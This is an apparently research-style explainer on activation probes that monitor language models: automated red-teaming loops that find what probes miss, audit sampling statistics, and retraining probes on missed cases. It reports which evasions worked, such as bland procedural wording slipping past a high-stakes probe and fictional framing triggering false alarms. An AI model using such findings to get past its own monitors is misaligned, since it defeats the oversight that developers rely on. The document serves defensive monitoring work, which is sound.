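If the retrained probe still misses many cases, it may need different activations. David and colleagues appended a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, asking the model to reflect on the message, and trained the probe on activations from the end of that text. The system then discards the added text, so it doesn't affect the answer. Because these activations come well after any typo, recall on prompts with typos was 98.7%. Average recall was still low when they left whole datasets out of training, rising only from 38.9% to 47.2%.

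The best token for the probe to read also depends on the attack. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the last token before the model's answer raised recall on HarmBench from 43% to 65%. On a set of email attacks, the same move reduced recall from 71% to 29%.

After a model update, a developer can also keep the old probe and learn a map from the new activations back to the old ones, using unlabelled prompts run through both models. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports that this repaired every probe that needed it, judged by AUROC. But Shire and Kim found that the FPR at the old threshold was often still wrong. It was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 of their tests with one kind of map, and in 13 of 27 with another. The threshold therefore needs checking even after a successful repair.

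## How are the cases a probe misses found?

A developer learns about a probe's false alarms because somebody reviews each flagged case, but normally nobody reviews the unflagged traffic, which contains the missed cases. To find them, the developer can write new positives until the probe misses some, or review part of the unflagged traffic. Writing positives can produce many missed cases in an afternoon, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Reviewing traffic can, though when harm is rare, even a large review may not contain a single missed case.

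### The search loop

Blandfort and Graham automated the writing of new cases. One language model, the attacker, writes conversations, and a second one, the judge, decides whether each conversation is really high-stakes. A run has 20 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The attacker writes five conversations that it expects a person to call high-stakes and the probe to call low-stakes.
2. The probe scores them.
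3. The judge, a version of GPT-5, labels them.
4. The attacker learns which conversations succeeded and why, and keeps the full history in view for the next round.

An attack succeeds only if the judge labels the conversation high-stakes and the probe does not. Without the judge, the attacker could succeed by writing a low-stakes conversation. The attacker has no access to the probe's weights or the model's activations, and it starts with only a brief description of the classifier.

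The attackers targeted a retrained version of McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probe. It was an attention probe, not a linear one, and had a mean AUROC of 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data. The table gives the share of each attacker's conversations that were confirmed misses at a threshold of 0.5.

| Attacker | First round | Rounds 11 to 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 8.0% | 63.6% |
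| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0% | 42.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0% | 22.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.0% | 3.7% |

The first-round figures probably come from only 25 conversations per attacker (five runs of five). If so, GPT-5's 8% is two conversations, and the true rate could be from 1% to 26%. Even so, GPT-5 clearly learned from the feedback. GPT-OSS-120B did not, although it is larger than the other two open models.

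Blandfort and Graham call these figures false negative rates, but they are shares of all valid conversations, including any that the judge rejected as low-stakes. The probe's miss rate among the conversations the judge accepted was therefore at least as high as the table shows.

Results varied a lot between runs. Gemma-3-27B reached 78% in one run against this probe and found nothing in two others. Attackers tended to settle on a strategy in the first three rounds and stick with it, so several short runs are likely to find more kinds of missed cases than one long run.

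### Which cases the probe missed

GPT-5 had the most success getting past the probe with administrative tasks that have important consequences but are described in a bland, procedural tone. In its notes at the end of one run, it reported that the probe usually caught similar tasks when the wording stressed legal trouble, emergencies or severe consequences. Llama-3.3-70B found that the probe missed vague language that only hints at a serious problem, and serious matters that come up in the middle of everyday conversation. McKenzie and colleagues had already noticed this last pattern.

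The probe therefore seems to rely partly on alarming vocabulary. A second search, for false alarms, supports this. GPT-5 got the probe to flag harmless texts by combining words from high-stakes fields with a statement that the situation was fictional or a training exercise. In the later rounds, 88% of its attempts succeeded.

A developer can also direct the search at a particular product. Blandfort and Graham told the attackers to stay within one of five settings, such as medical or financial conversations, and used a probe on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-5's average success rate fell from 85% to 76%, while Gemma-3-27B's rose from 33% to 44%, perhaps because the narrower task left it fewer options. The figures for single settings are rough, since each comes from one run. One table gives 46% for GPT-5 in medical conversations, and another gives 80%.

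The loop is harder to use on deception probes. An attacker can write both sides of a high-stakes conversation, but a deception probe needs to catch the monitored model's own lies, so the attacker can write only the prompt and the model has to produce the lie.

### When the judge is wrong

The search keeps the cases where the probe and the judge disagree. Some of these disagreements are the judge's mistakes, which can make up most of the kept cases even when the judge is fairly accurate.

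The better the probe, the larger the share of judge errors among the reported misses. Suppose an attacker writes 1,000 conversations, of which 800 are high-stakes and 200 are harmless. The probe misses 5% of the high-stakes ones, or 40, and the judge confirms 38 of them. The probe correctly lets 190 of the harmless ones pass, but the judge wrongly labels 10% of those as high-stakes, which adds 19. A third of the 57 reported misses are therefore harmless conversations. If the probe had missed half of the high-stakes conversations, the judge would have confirmed 380 real misses, and the same 19 errors would be only about 5% of the list.

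Feedback may increase that share, because an attacker that adapts to the probe also adapts to the judge. Blandfort and Graham read some of the results and mostly agreed with the judge's labels, but they disagreed on some administrative requests. In one, a user had trouble updating the mailing address on an investment account, and the judge labeled the request high-stakes because it involved access to a financial account. Administrative tasks were also GPT-5's most productive topic, so some of its 63.6% may be judge errors. This attacker and the judge were both versions of GPT-5, so the judge's labels may have been easier for it to predict than for the other attackers.

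A mislabelled case does more damage if the developer trains on it, because logistic regression changes the weights in proportion to (y − p)x, where y is the label, p is the probe's score and x is the activation. A positive that the probe scores at 0.95 contributes 0.05x. A harmless conversation scored at 0.05 but wrongly labelled 1 contributes 0.95x, which is 19 times as much for an activation of the same length. A real false negative with the same score would change the weights as much, but the mislabelled conversation trains the probe to flag harmless text.

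Blandfort and Graham suggest having the judge score cases from 1 to 100 and accepting only the unambiguous ones, or describing the concept to the judge in more detail. Suppose a stricter judge in the example above confirms only 70% of the real misses but wrongly accepts just 1% of the harmless conversations. The list then has 28 real misses and about two errors. The developer loses ten real misses that the first judge would have confirmed, probably the subtle ones.

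### Rewriting known attacks

Kramár and colleagues started from short cyberattack requests that experts had already labelled. For each request, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a story that included it as a natural part of the prompt. This produced 534 prompts, 431 of them for the final test. The averaging linear probe missed about half of the prompts in that test.

Rewriting a request can accidentally remove the harm from it, and the probe would be right to let the new prompt pass. To exclude such cases, an automated rater compares the model's answer to the rewritten prompt with the answer that a version of Gemini without safety training gives to the original request. The attack counts as a success only if it gets past the monitor and the first answer is at least as harmful as the second. This check is stricter than labelling the prompt alone, but it also excludes harmful prompts that the model refuses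 to answer, even though a developer might still want a monitor to catch them.

The first version of this search was a loop like the one above. The attacker had up to ten turns at each request and learned after each turn whether it had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. Kramár and colleagues ran this on 100 requests, 20 times each, and compared it with simply repeating the first turn. If M of the N = 20 first attempts at a request succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in T independent attempts is

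P = 1 − (1 − M/N)^T

With a success rate of 20% on every request, ten attempts would succeed at least once 89% of the time. If half of the requests had a rate of 40% and the other half could never succeed, that figure would be only 50%, so P has to be calculated for each request separately and then averaged. By this measure, independent repetition beat the loop for every number of turns above one. Feedback helped the attacker slightly more when it also saw successes and failures from other runs, but the gain over repetition was negligible.

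Improving the attacker's instructions with AlphaEvolve, the automated program-search system, helped more, raising the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 26%. In early runs, AlphaEvolve also produced extremely long prompts that crashed the servers, and the scoring rule counted the missing answers as successes. Kramár and colleagues changed the rule to count them as failures.

Feedback greatly helped GPT-5 in one study but barely helped the Gemini attacker in the other. The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. GPT-5 could write about anything high-stakes, so once it found a weakness, it could keep writing variations on it. The Gemini attacker had to preserve a particular harmful request and get the model to answer it, which left less room to use what it had learned. If so, many of GPT-5's later successes exploit the same few weaknesses. A developer who wants varied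 examples may do better with many independent rewrites of different known cases.

### Why the success rate isn't a miss rate

An attacker chooses what to write, so its success rate depends on how well it finds weak spots, whereas recall depends on how often those weak spots occur in real traffic. Suppose that a probe misses 80% of high-stakes conversations in a bland administrative tone and 10% of all others. An attacker that has found this weakness will succeed about 80% of the time if the judge accepts its conversations. The probe's recall depends on how common the bland tone is among real high-stakes conversations:

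| Share with a bland tone | Recall |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 89.9% |
| 5% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 55.0% |

The attacker would have the same success rate in all three cases, so somebody has to look at real traffic to find out which row applies. The attacker's success rate may be more informative about people who deliberately try to evade the monitor, because they may look for the same weak spots as the attacker.

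### Auditing a random 5%

OpenAI reviews a random 5% of the traffic that its probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, it does this because it is still assessing whether the probes detect unknown forms of misalignment. A random sample suits this purpose because nobody has to guess what the misses look like.

The difficulty is that the sample contains few misses. Take a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and a probe that catches 90 of these and misses 10. About 990,000 exchanges are unflagged, so the audit covers about 49,500. Each miss has a 95% chance of being left out, and the chance that the audit contains none of them is

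0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

So 60% of the time, the developer sees no misses at all. To find out how many misses could be hidden behind such a result, look for the largest number M for which seeing none still has at least a 5% chance:

0.95^M ≥ 0.05, so M ≤ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

So if an audit finds no misses, the probe could still have missed up to 58 cases, at 95% confidence. With 90 cases caught, its recall could be as low as 90/(90 + 58), or 61%.

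If the audit does contain misses, each one represents about 20 in the full traffic. For C catches, k misses found and an audited share f, the estimate is

recall ≈ C / (C + k/f)

With C = 90 and f = 0.05, the possible results are far apart:

| Misses found | Estimated recall | Most misses compatible with this (95%) | Lowest recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100% | 58 | 61% |
| 1 | 82% | 92 | 49% |
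| 2 | 69% | 123 | 42% |

In this example, the estimate can't equal the true recall of 90%, and it averages 91.5%, which is slightly too high. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), on document search, describes the same approach of sampling both the retrieved and the unretrieved documents, and notes that this kind of estimator is biased. If the developer also reviews only a sample of the flagged cases, C is an estimate too and adds its own error.

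More traffic helps, even if the audited share stays at 5%. The limit of 58 misses depends only on that share, so a clean audit after 900 catches would mean a recall of at least 900/958, or 94%. Auditing 20% of the unflagged traffic also helps. It lowers the limit to 13 misses, so recall after 90 catches is at least 87%, but it takes four times as much reviewing.

Sampling all traffic at random, flagged or not, is even less efficient. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 100 labelled positives for a useful estimate of recall. If true recall is 90%, that gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about a million labelled exchanges to contain 100 positives. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) analyses the variance and also concludes that plain random sampling becomes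 impractical for estimating recall when positives are rare.

### Reviewers make mistakes too

All this assumes that the reviewer recognises every miss in the sample. The reviewer is often another language model, which may miss the same cases as the probe. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of the rewritten cyberattacks from Kramár and colleagues, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%.

Suppose the reviewer recognises 66% of the misses it sees. The chance that the audit finds any particular miss drops from 5% to 0.05 × 0.66 = 3.3%. A clean audit is then compatible with up to 89 misses, and recall could be as low as 50%. No audit, however large, will find misses that the reviewer can never recognise.

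The reviewer's false alarms, by contrast, inflate the estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts. At that rate, it would flag about 100 false misses among the 49,500 audited exchanges, which contain an average of only 0.5 real misses. Multiplying by 20 would then give an estimate of about 2,000 misses instead of 10. People therefore need to check each flagged exchange, which would take about eight hours at five minutes each. Checking the whole sample by hand would take more than 4,000 hours.

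### Sampling where misses are more likely

Social media companies have the same problem with rare violations. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that it should mean precision and recall. Estimating recall requires labels for posts that the system let pass, which gets very expensive with plain random sampling. They propose stratified sampling, in which a trained classifier divides the posts into groups and reviewers sample some groups more heavily than others. Each violation they find counts in inverse proportion to its group's sampling rate. In their simulations, this method estimated recall efficiently.

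Reviewers are more likely to find a probe's hard false negatives if the groups they sample from are formed by a different classifier with different weaknesses. Hard false negatives have low probe scores by definition. If the groups are based on the probe's own score and reviewers sample heavily just below the threshold, they find near misses, but the hard false negatives fall in the group they sample least.

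Suppose that a second classifier ranks the 990,000 unflagged exchanges and puts nine of the ten misses among its top 10,000. A developer who can review 49,500 exchanges could review all of these 10,000 and a random 4% of the rest. Reviewers who make no mistakes would find at least nine misses, whereas the plain audit finds half a miss on average. However, even if the 4% sample contains no misses, the rest of the traffic could still contain more than 70. Stratified sampling gives a better estimate and many more examples to learn from, but it doesn't give a much better guarantee that few misses remain.

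OpenAI describes LASER, which combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to identify the most valuable data for safety evaluations.

### Disagreements with a stronger monitor

A developer with the budget can run a stronger monitor on all the traffic for a while and collect the cases that it flags and the probe doesn't. Once people remove the stronger monitor's false alarms, the remaining cases are real misses from real traffic. A simple estimate of recall is the share of the stronger monitor's correct detections that the probe also flagged.

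This estimate is too high if both monitors tend to miss the same cases. Suppose that 80 of 100 harmful exchanges are obvious and 20 are subtle. The probe catches 95% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, so its recall is 78%. The stronger monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 25% of the subtle ones, or 81 exchanges. If the monitors make independent mistakes within each group, the probe also flags about 73 of those 81. The estimated recall is then 90% instead of 78%, because most of the subtle cases are missing from the comparison.

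SecurityBrief, a technology news site, reports a similar limit for an earlier OpenAI system that monitored internal coding agents. OpenAI said it couldn't yet confidently measure false negative rates on open-ended real traffic without more targeted control evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

A deliberate search can also guide an audit. Once a search has shown that a probe misses bland administrative conversations, a developer can look for that style in the unflagged traffic and sample it heavily. If 2,000 unflagged conversations fit the pattern and reviewers find six high-stakes ones in a random 200 of them, the probe has missed about 60 cases of this kind, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20 to 130. A plain 5% audit of the same traffic would have found about three of them, and reviewers would have had no sign that those cases were related.

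## What does retraining on missed cases do to a linear probe?

Retraining on missed cases turns the probe's weight vector w towards the features that those cases share. At a fixed false positive rate (FPR), this raises recall on similar cases and usually lowers it on the positives that the probe already caught. The size of the gain depends on what information the model's activations contain, because a new w can use information that the old one ignored but can't add any.

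### The retraining loop

A developer can train on misses as follows:

1. Train the probe on labelled examples and set the threshold for the intended FPR.
2. Search for positives that score below the threshold, by writing new ones or by reviewing unflagged traffic.
3. Confirm the label of each miss.
4. Set some of the confirmed misses aside for testing. Add the others to the training set, perhaps with extra weight, together with harmless texts in the same style.
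5. Retrain on the whole set, including the old examples.
6. Reset the threshold on harmless texts that were not used in training.
7. Measure recall on the misses set aside and on the old test positives, then search again with the new probe as the target.

Choosing the threshold requires fresh negatives, because training lowers the scores of the negatives in the training set and new harmless texts tend to score higher. A threshold that gives a 1% false positive rate on the training negatives would therefore give a higher rate in use, and some of the apparent gain in recall would come from the lower threshold.

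Holding some misses out of retraining for testing matters because a linear probe can memorise its training examples. With d weights and a constant, it can fit any labels on up to d + 1 examples, barring coincidences such as three points lying on one line. For activations with 4,096 entries, that is 4,097 examples. A retrained probe could therefore flag every miss in its training set without getting better at catching new ones.

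### Why a missed case pulls so hard on the weights

In logistic regression, as noted earlier, each example changes w in proportion to (y − p)x. For a positive, y = 1, so a training step of size η changes the weights by

Δw = η(1 − p)x

A confidently missed positive with a score of −3 has p ≈ 0.05, so its weight in the gradient for w is about 0.95. An easy positive with a score of +5 has p ≈ 0.993 and a weight of about 0.007. At the start of retraining, 20 such misses have a total weight of 19, while 1,000 easy positives have a total weight of less than 7.

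The step also changes the scores of other texts. If the constant b is updated too, a text with activation x′ gains

Δz′ = η(1 − p)(x·x′ + 1)

Retraining a linear probe on a missed case raises the score of any text whose activation resembles that of the miss, whether or not the text is harmful. If the probe missed harmful requests written in a bland administrative tone, training on them alone would also raise the scores of harmless administrative requests.

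Harmless texts in the same style counteract this. Each one pulls w away from its activation with weight p, which rises with the text's score. When the two pulls are equally strong, their sum points along the difference between the two activations, and whatever the texts have in common cancels out. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that probes trained on standard data flagged a median of 80% of the harmless twins of attacked conversations. With matched negatives in the training set, the figure was 17% in applications seen during training.

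The pull of a miss weakens as its score rises. With the regularised loss used earlier, training ends when

w = (1/2λn) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ

The final w is a weighted sum of the training activations. The examples the probe still gets wrong, including any mislabelled ones, count the most in this sum.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose an activation has only two entries. The first reflects the concept the probe should detect, and the second reflects a surface cue, such as alarming vocabulary. Harmless texts centre on (0, 0) and the old positives on (1, 3), so the two groups' means differ three times as much in the cue as in the concept. The missed positives have the concept without the cue, so they centre on (1, 0). Within each group, the two entries are independent and normally distributed with variance 1.

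Linear discriminant analysis on the old data gives w = (1, 3). For a group of positives with centre m,

recall = Φ(w·m/‖w‖ − t)

where t is the threshold, in standard deviations above the mean harmless score. A threshold halfway between the two old centres has t = √10/2 ≈ 1.58, which gives an FPR of 5.7%. The probe then catches Φ(3.16 − 1.58) = 94% of the old positives but only Φ(0.32 − 1.58) = 10% of the missed kind.

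Now the developer adds as many missed positives as there are old ones and gives positives and negatives equal total weight:

1. The centre of all positives moves to (1, 1.5).
2. The cue now varies more among positives, because half of them centre on 3 and half on 0. This adds 1.5² = 2.25 to its variance, making it 3.25. Averaged with the variance of 1 among harmless texts, that is 2.125.
3. Dividing the difference in means by the variance for each entry gives w = (1, 1.5/2.125) ≈ (1, 0.71).
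4. With the threshold reset to 5.7% FPR, recall on the missed kind is Φ(0.82 − 1.58) = 22%, and recall on the old positives is Φ(2.55 − 1.58) = 83%.

Recall on the missed kind more than doubles but is still low. The best w for these cases is (1, 0), which ignores the cue and catches 28% of them. No classifier, linear or not, can do better given only these two entries, because the best test between two normal distributions with the same covariance is linear. A more flexible classifier could only reduce the trade-off between catching these cases and catching the old positives.

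The outcome is much better if the activations encode the concept more strongly. With a concept separation of 3 instead of 1, the old positives centre on (3, 3) and the missed ones on (3, 0). The halfway threshold then gives an FPR of 1.7%. The table shows recall for both versions as the share of misses among the training positives increases:

| Share of misses | Weak concept: missed kind | Weak concept: old positives | Strong concept: missed kind | Strong concept: old positives |
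| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 94% | 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 13% | 94% | 66% | 98% |
| 50% | 22% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| 90% | 27% | 51% | 81% | 86% |
| 100% | 28% | 28% | 81% | 81% |

The bottom row shows the best result a linear probe can reach on the missed kind of case. A developer can estimate this limit for a real probe by training a separate probe on only the misses and harmless texts, then testing it on held-out cases.

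Retraining can also lower overall recall. With the weak concept and equal numbers of missed cases and old positives in training, the probe gains 12 points on the missed kind and loses 11 on the old positives. Overall recall then rises only if the missed kind makes up more than about 48% of real positives. With the strong concept, that threshold is about 15%, and it falls to about 3% if misses are a tenth of the training positives. A deliberate search can produce far more misses of one kind than real traffic contains, so using all of them at full weight may be a mistake.

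An alternative to retraining is to keep the old probe and lower its threshold. To catch 79% of the missed kind of case in the strong version, the old probe would need an FPR of 9.3% instead of 1.7%. Retraining is clearly better there, unless the probe is the first stage of a cascade that can handle the extra false alarms.

Retraining therefore recovers only what the activations encode linearly. The activations may also encode a concept in a way that a linear probe can't detect. For example, if harmful texts lie on both sides of the harmless ones along some direction, a linear probe with a strict threshold can catch only those on one side, no matter how many examples from the other side it is trained on.

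### Why small perturbations can't replace missed texts

Finding missed texts takes work, so it is tempting to create difficult examples by changing the activations directly. Take a positive with activation x and add a perturbation δ whose length is at most ε. The new score is

w·(x + δ) + b = (w·x + b) + w·δ

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is never below −ε‖w‖. It reaches that value when δ points straight against w:

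δ = −ε w/‖w‖

The worst perturbation therefore lowers the score of every positive by exactly ε‖w‖, and it raises the score of every negative by the same amount. For a positive with score z, training against it replaces the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with

log(1 + e^−(z − ε‖w‖))

A positive now has a low loss only if its score z is much larger than ε‖w‖. Since z/‖w‖ is the activation's distance from the boundary where the score is zero, the new loss penalizes small margins and favors boundaries more than ε away from the training examples.

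The same holds for other ways of measuring the size of a perturbation. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) studies logistic regression in which each entry of the input can change by at most c, which can lower the score by at most c times the sum of the absolute weights. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) shows in general that adversarial training of a linear classifier acts as a penalty on the size of w, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. If the classes are linearly separable, the most robust linear classifier has the largest margin, a result that *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) revisits.

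A wider margin can help against small changes, but the perturbed copies contain no new examples of the concept. The perturbation lies along w, and w is a weighted sum of the training activations. A direction missing from all the original activations is therefore missing from the perturbed copies too, and the retrained w can't include it.

In the two-feature example with the weak concept, w is (1, 3). Moving the centre of the old positives against w until it scores as low as the centre of the missed positives takes it from (1, 3) to (0.1, 0.3). That point is near the centre of the harmless texts and far from the missed positives at (1, 0). Training on copies of the old positives moved this way wouldn't make the probe rely less on the cue, because the copies keep the cue and the concept in the old ratio of three to one, while real missed texts have the concept without the cue.

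### Two earlier methods

Researchers were training classifiers on their own mistakes well before anyone used probes as monitors. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to fix classifiers that rely on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of photos of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, so a network trained in the usual way often misclassifies waterbirds on land.

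Their method trains a network for a limited time and collects the training examples the network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on all the data, with each mistake repeated a fixed number of times. In the Waterbirds dataset, waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the training data but 19% of the mistakes. The method does not require anyone to label the backgrounds in the training set.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) replaced only the network's last layer, a linear classifier, which is nearly the same as retraining a linear probe. They trained the new layer by logistic regression on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from every combination of label and cue. They repeated this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights.

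Both papers report accuracy on the worst group, meaning the combination of label and cue on which a classifier does worst. When that group consists of positives, its accuracy is the recall on them. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy and then average accuracy, as Kirichenko and colleagues list them:

| Task | Standard training | Just Train Twice | New last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
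| Waterbird or landbird | 75% / 98% | 87% / 93% | 93% / 94% |
| Blond hair or not | 47% / 95% | 81% / 88% | 88% / 91% |
| Relation between two sentences | 66% / 83% | 73% / 79% | 75% / 82% |
| Toxic comment or not | 56% / 92% | 69% / 91% | 70% / 87% |

Both methods raise the worst group's accuracy on every task and lower the average accuracy, the same trade-off as in the two-feature example. The new last layer has an advantage because its training set has labels for the cue, while Just Train Twice needs those labels only on a validation set, to choose its settings.

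Just Train Twice still needs group labels in the validation data to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings with the best average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, lower than with standard training. A developer who judges a retrained probe only by its average performance could likewise choose one that is worse on the missed cases.

Liu and colleagues also tried replacing every mistake with a random example from the same group, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only from 86.7% to 86%. The individual mistakes mattered much less than the mix of groups among them. In another experiment, they updated the set of mistakes during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when they updated it every 50 passes through the data but 77.1% when they updated it every 10 passes, and they don't know why. This is a reason to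 keep the misses from earlier searches in a probe's training set instead of replacing them with the latest ones, although a probe's convex loss may make it less sensitive to such changes.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested why a new last layer can be enough. They trained a network on data in which the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but this rose to 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. A new last layer didn't work well when the task was to tell cars from trucks and a simple handwritten digit always matched the label.

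For a probe on a language model, biased training data is less likely to keep the concept out of the activations, because training the probe doesn't change the model. But the language model wasn't trained to separate the probe's two classes, so a linear probe may not be able to separate them.

### When a new last layer isn't enough

Later work found a ceiling like the one in the two-feature example. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied Kirichenko and colleagues' method to photos of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training set had a coloured patch beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. Retraining the last layer raised recall on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but it also raised the FPR on benign lesions without a patch from about 6% to 22%.

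Part of this change may be equivalent to lowering the threshold. Benign photos outnumbered malignant ones by more than seven to one in the original training set, whereas the retraining set had equal numbers. Training on a balanced set makes logistic regression more likely to predict "malignant" at the same threshold. Adjusting the threshold to restore the old FPR would show how much of the gain in recall came from better separation of the two classes.

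Le and colleagues also looked at individual entries of the network's last hidden layer. Some responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch, and the new last layer could tell these apart. Others responded to the lesion only when there was no patch, and to the patch when there was one. The new last layer kept some of these mixed entries, and a linear classifier can't use an entry's response to the lesion without also using its response to the patch, unless other entries cancel the patch response.

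### Which misses to add, and with how much weight

The gradient gives the largest weight to the most confidently missed cases, but these aren't always the best ones to train on. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, selected the held-out examples with the highest loss and adjusted only the last layer on them. They compared this with random examples, and with examples on which the finished network disagreed most with an earlier version of itself. These are the worst-group accuracies:

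| Task | Highest loss | Random | Most disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbird or landbird | 92.6% | 91.1% | 93.0% |
| Blond hair or not | 83.0% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| Relation between two sentences | 72.2% | 65.0% | 70.7% |
| Toxic comment or not | 62.7% | 80.5% | 79.1% |

On toxic comments, retraining on the hardest examples gave far worse results than retraining on random ones. LaBonte and colleagues note that selecting by loss picks the most difficult or noisiest examples, and the last layer often couldn't fit them even in training. On the sentence task, the last layer's accuracy on the selected examples was as low as 0%, although its worst-group accuracy on the test set was higher than with the other two methods. A developer with many misses could compare a probe trained on the hardest ones with one trained on a random sample of all confirmed misses.

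Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer helps mainly because the groups are better balanced. They varied the ratio of rare to common groups in the original training set and the retraining set. Retraining clearly helped only when the retraining set had a higher share of the rare groups than the original set. This agrees with the experiment in which Liu and colleagues replaced the mistakes with random examples from the same groups.

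Some methods change the balance without any group labels. Hill and colleagues describe one that gives each held-out example within a class a weight proportional to

e^(−γp)

where p is the first model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 4, a miss with p = 0.05 counts about 43 times as much as an easy case with p = 0.99, in addition to its larger gradient. The formula gives the same extra weight to a mislabelled example with p = 0.05.

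Extra weight may have little effect if the training data are linearly separable. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights mattered early in training, but for most ratios the effect had disappeared by the end. For a high score z, the logistic loss is about e⁻ᶻ, and multiplying it by a weight c gives

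c·e⁻ᶻ = e^−(z − ln c)

Giving a missed case a weight of 10 acts like reducing its score by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. On separable data without regularisation, training keeps increasing ‖w‖ and with it all the scores, until a difference of 2.3 no longer matters. The direction of w then depends only on the examples closest to the boundary. Regularisation keeps ‖w‖ finite, so weighting the misses still has some effect, and the same weight can give quite different probes depending on the regularisation strength λ.

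The number of examples matters as well. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated which weight on the rarer class makes its error rate equal to that of the common class. If π is the share of the rarer class and δ is the number of activation entries divided by the number of examples, then for normal classes and a squared loss the weight is

ρ = (1 − π)/π + ((1 − π)/π − 1) · δ/(2π − δ)

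The first term is the usual ratio of class sizes, which is 4 when π = 0.2. For the same π, with five examples per entry (δ = 0.2), the right weight is 7. If δ exceeds 2π, no weight is large enough.

This result applies only loosely to missed cases, because a threshold reset can correct an imbalance between positives and negatives but not a shortage of one kind of positive. Still, the result suggests that a weight tuned on a large training set may be too small for a smaller one. Stromberg and colleagues also found that upweighting the rarer class works better than discarding examples of the common one. If the rarer class is 10% of the data, balancing the classes by discarding leaves only a fifth of the examples to fit the same number of parameters.

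## Does training on missed cases help on data nobody searched?

A retrained probe should do better on misses like those in its new training data. To find out how much further the gain reaches, a developer needs results on three sets of positives, all kept out of retraining:

- Same kind: misses from the same search, which the developer set aside before retraining.
- New kind: positives from other datasets, or misses of a sort that the search never produced.
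- Fresh search: misses that an attacker finds with the retrained probe as the target.

The three results can differ widely. Suppose harmful requests come in ten equally common styles, and a probe misses 80% of requests in each of three styles and 5% in each of the other seven. A search finds one of the three weak styles, and retraining cuts its miss rate to 20% without changing the miss rates for the other nine.

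| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall on the style the search found | 20% | 80% |
| Recall on the other two weak styles | 20% | 20% |
| Success rate of an attacker using a weak style | 80% | 80% |
| Recall on all positives | 72.5% | 78.5% |

A developer who tested only on the same kind of miss would report a 60-point gain in recall, although overall recall rose by 6 points and the next attacker evades the probe as often as the last one did. None of the studies below reports recall on all three sets.

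### A probe retrained on its own mistakes

Few published experiments seem to retrain an activation probe on its own adversarial false negatives. Checkervarty (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, but the training data included false alarms as well as misses, and the results are AUROCs rather than recall.

The probes gave each token of a conversation a linear score based on activations from Gemma 3 27B, then averaged the scores, with more weight on high-scoring tokens. The three probes were for high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each started from 50 synthetic examples and went through ten rounds of search with an attacker and a judge, as in the work of Blandfort and Graham. In every round, the attacker made about 150 attempts at each type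 of error. Checkervarty added the mistakes that the judge confirmed with high confidence to the training set, each with a minimally edited copy that had the opposite label, then trained a new probe on everything collected so far.

Half of the searches were blind, meaning the attacker and judge knew only the concept. In the informed searches, they also had a description of the kinds of conversation in the test sets. Only the blind searches show what happens on data nobody searched. The table gives AUROC on the held-out datasets, averaged over four attackers. For comparison, the last two columns give the average AUROC of probes trained on 590 ordinary synthetic examples written by language models with and without a similar description.

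| Concept | Before the search | Blind search | Informed search | Ordinary examples, no description | Ordinary examples, with description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes situation | 0.850 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.877 | 0.933 |
| Harmful reply | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| Instruction followed | 0.742 | 0.785 | 0.867 | 0.712 | 0.841 |

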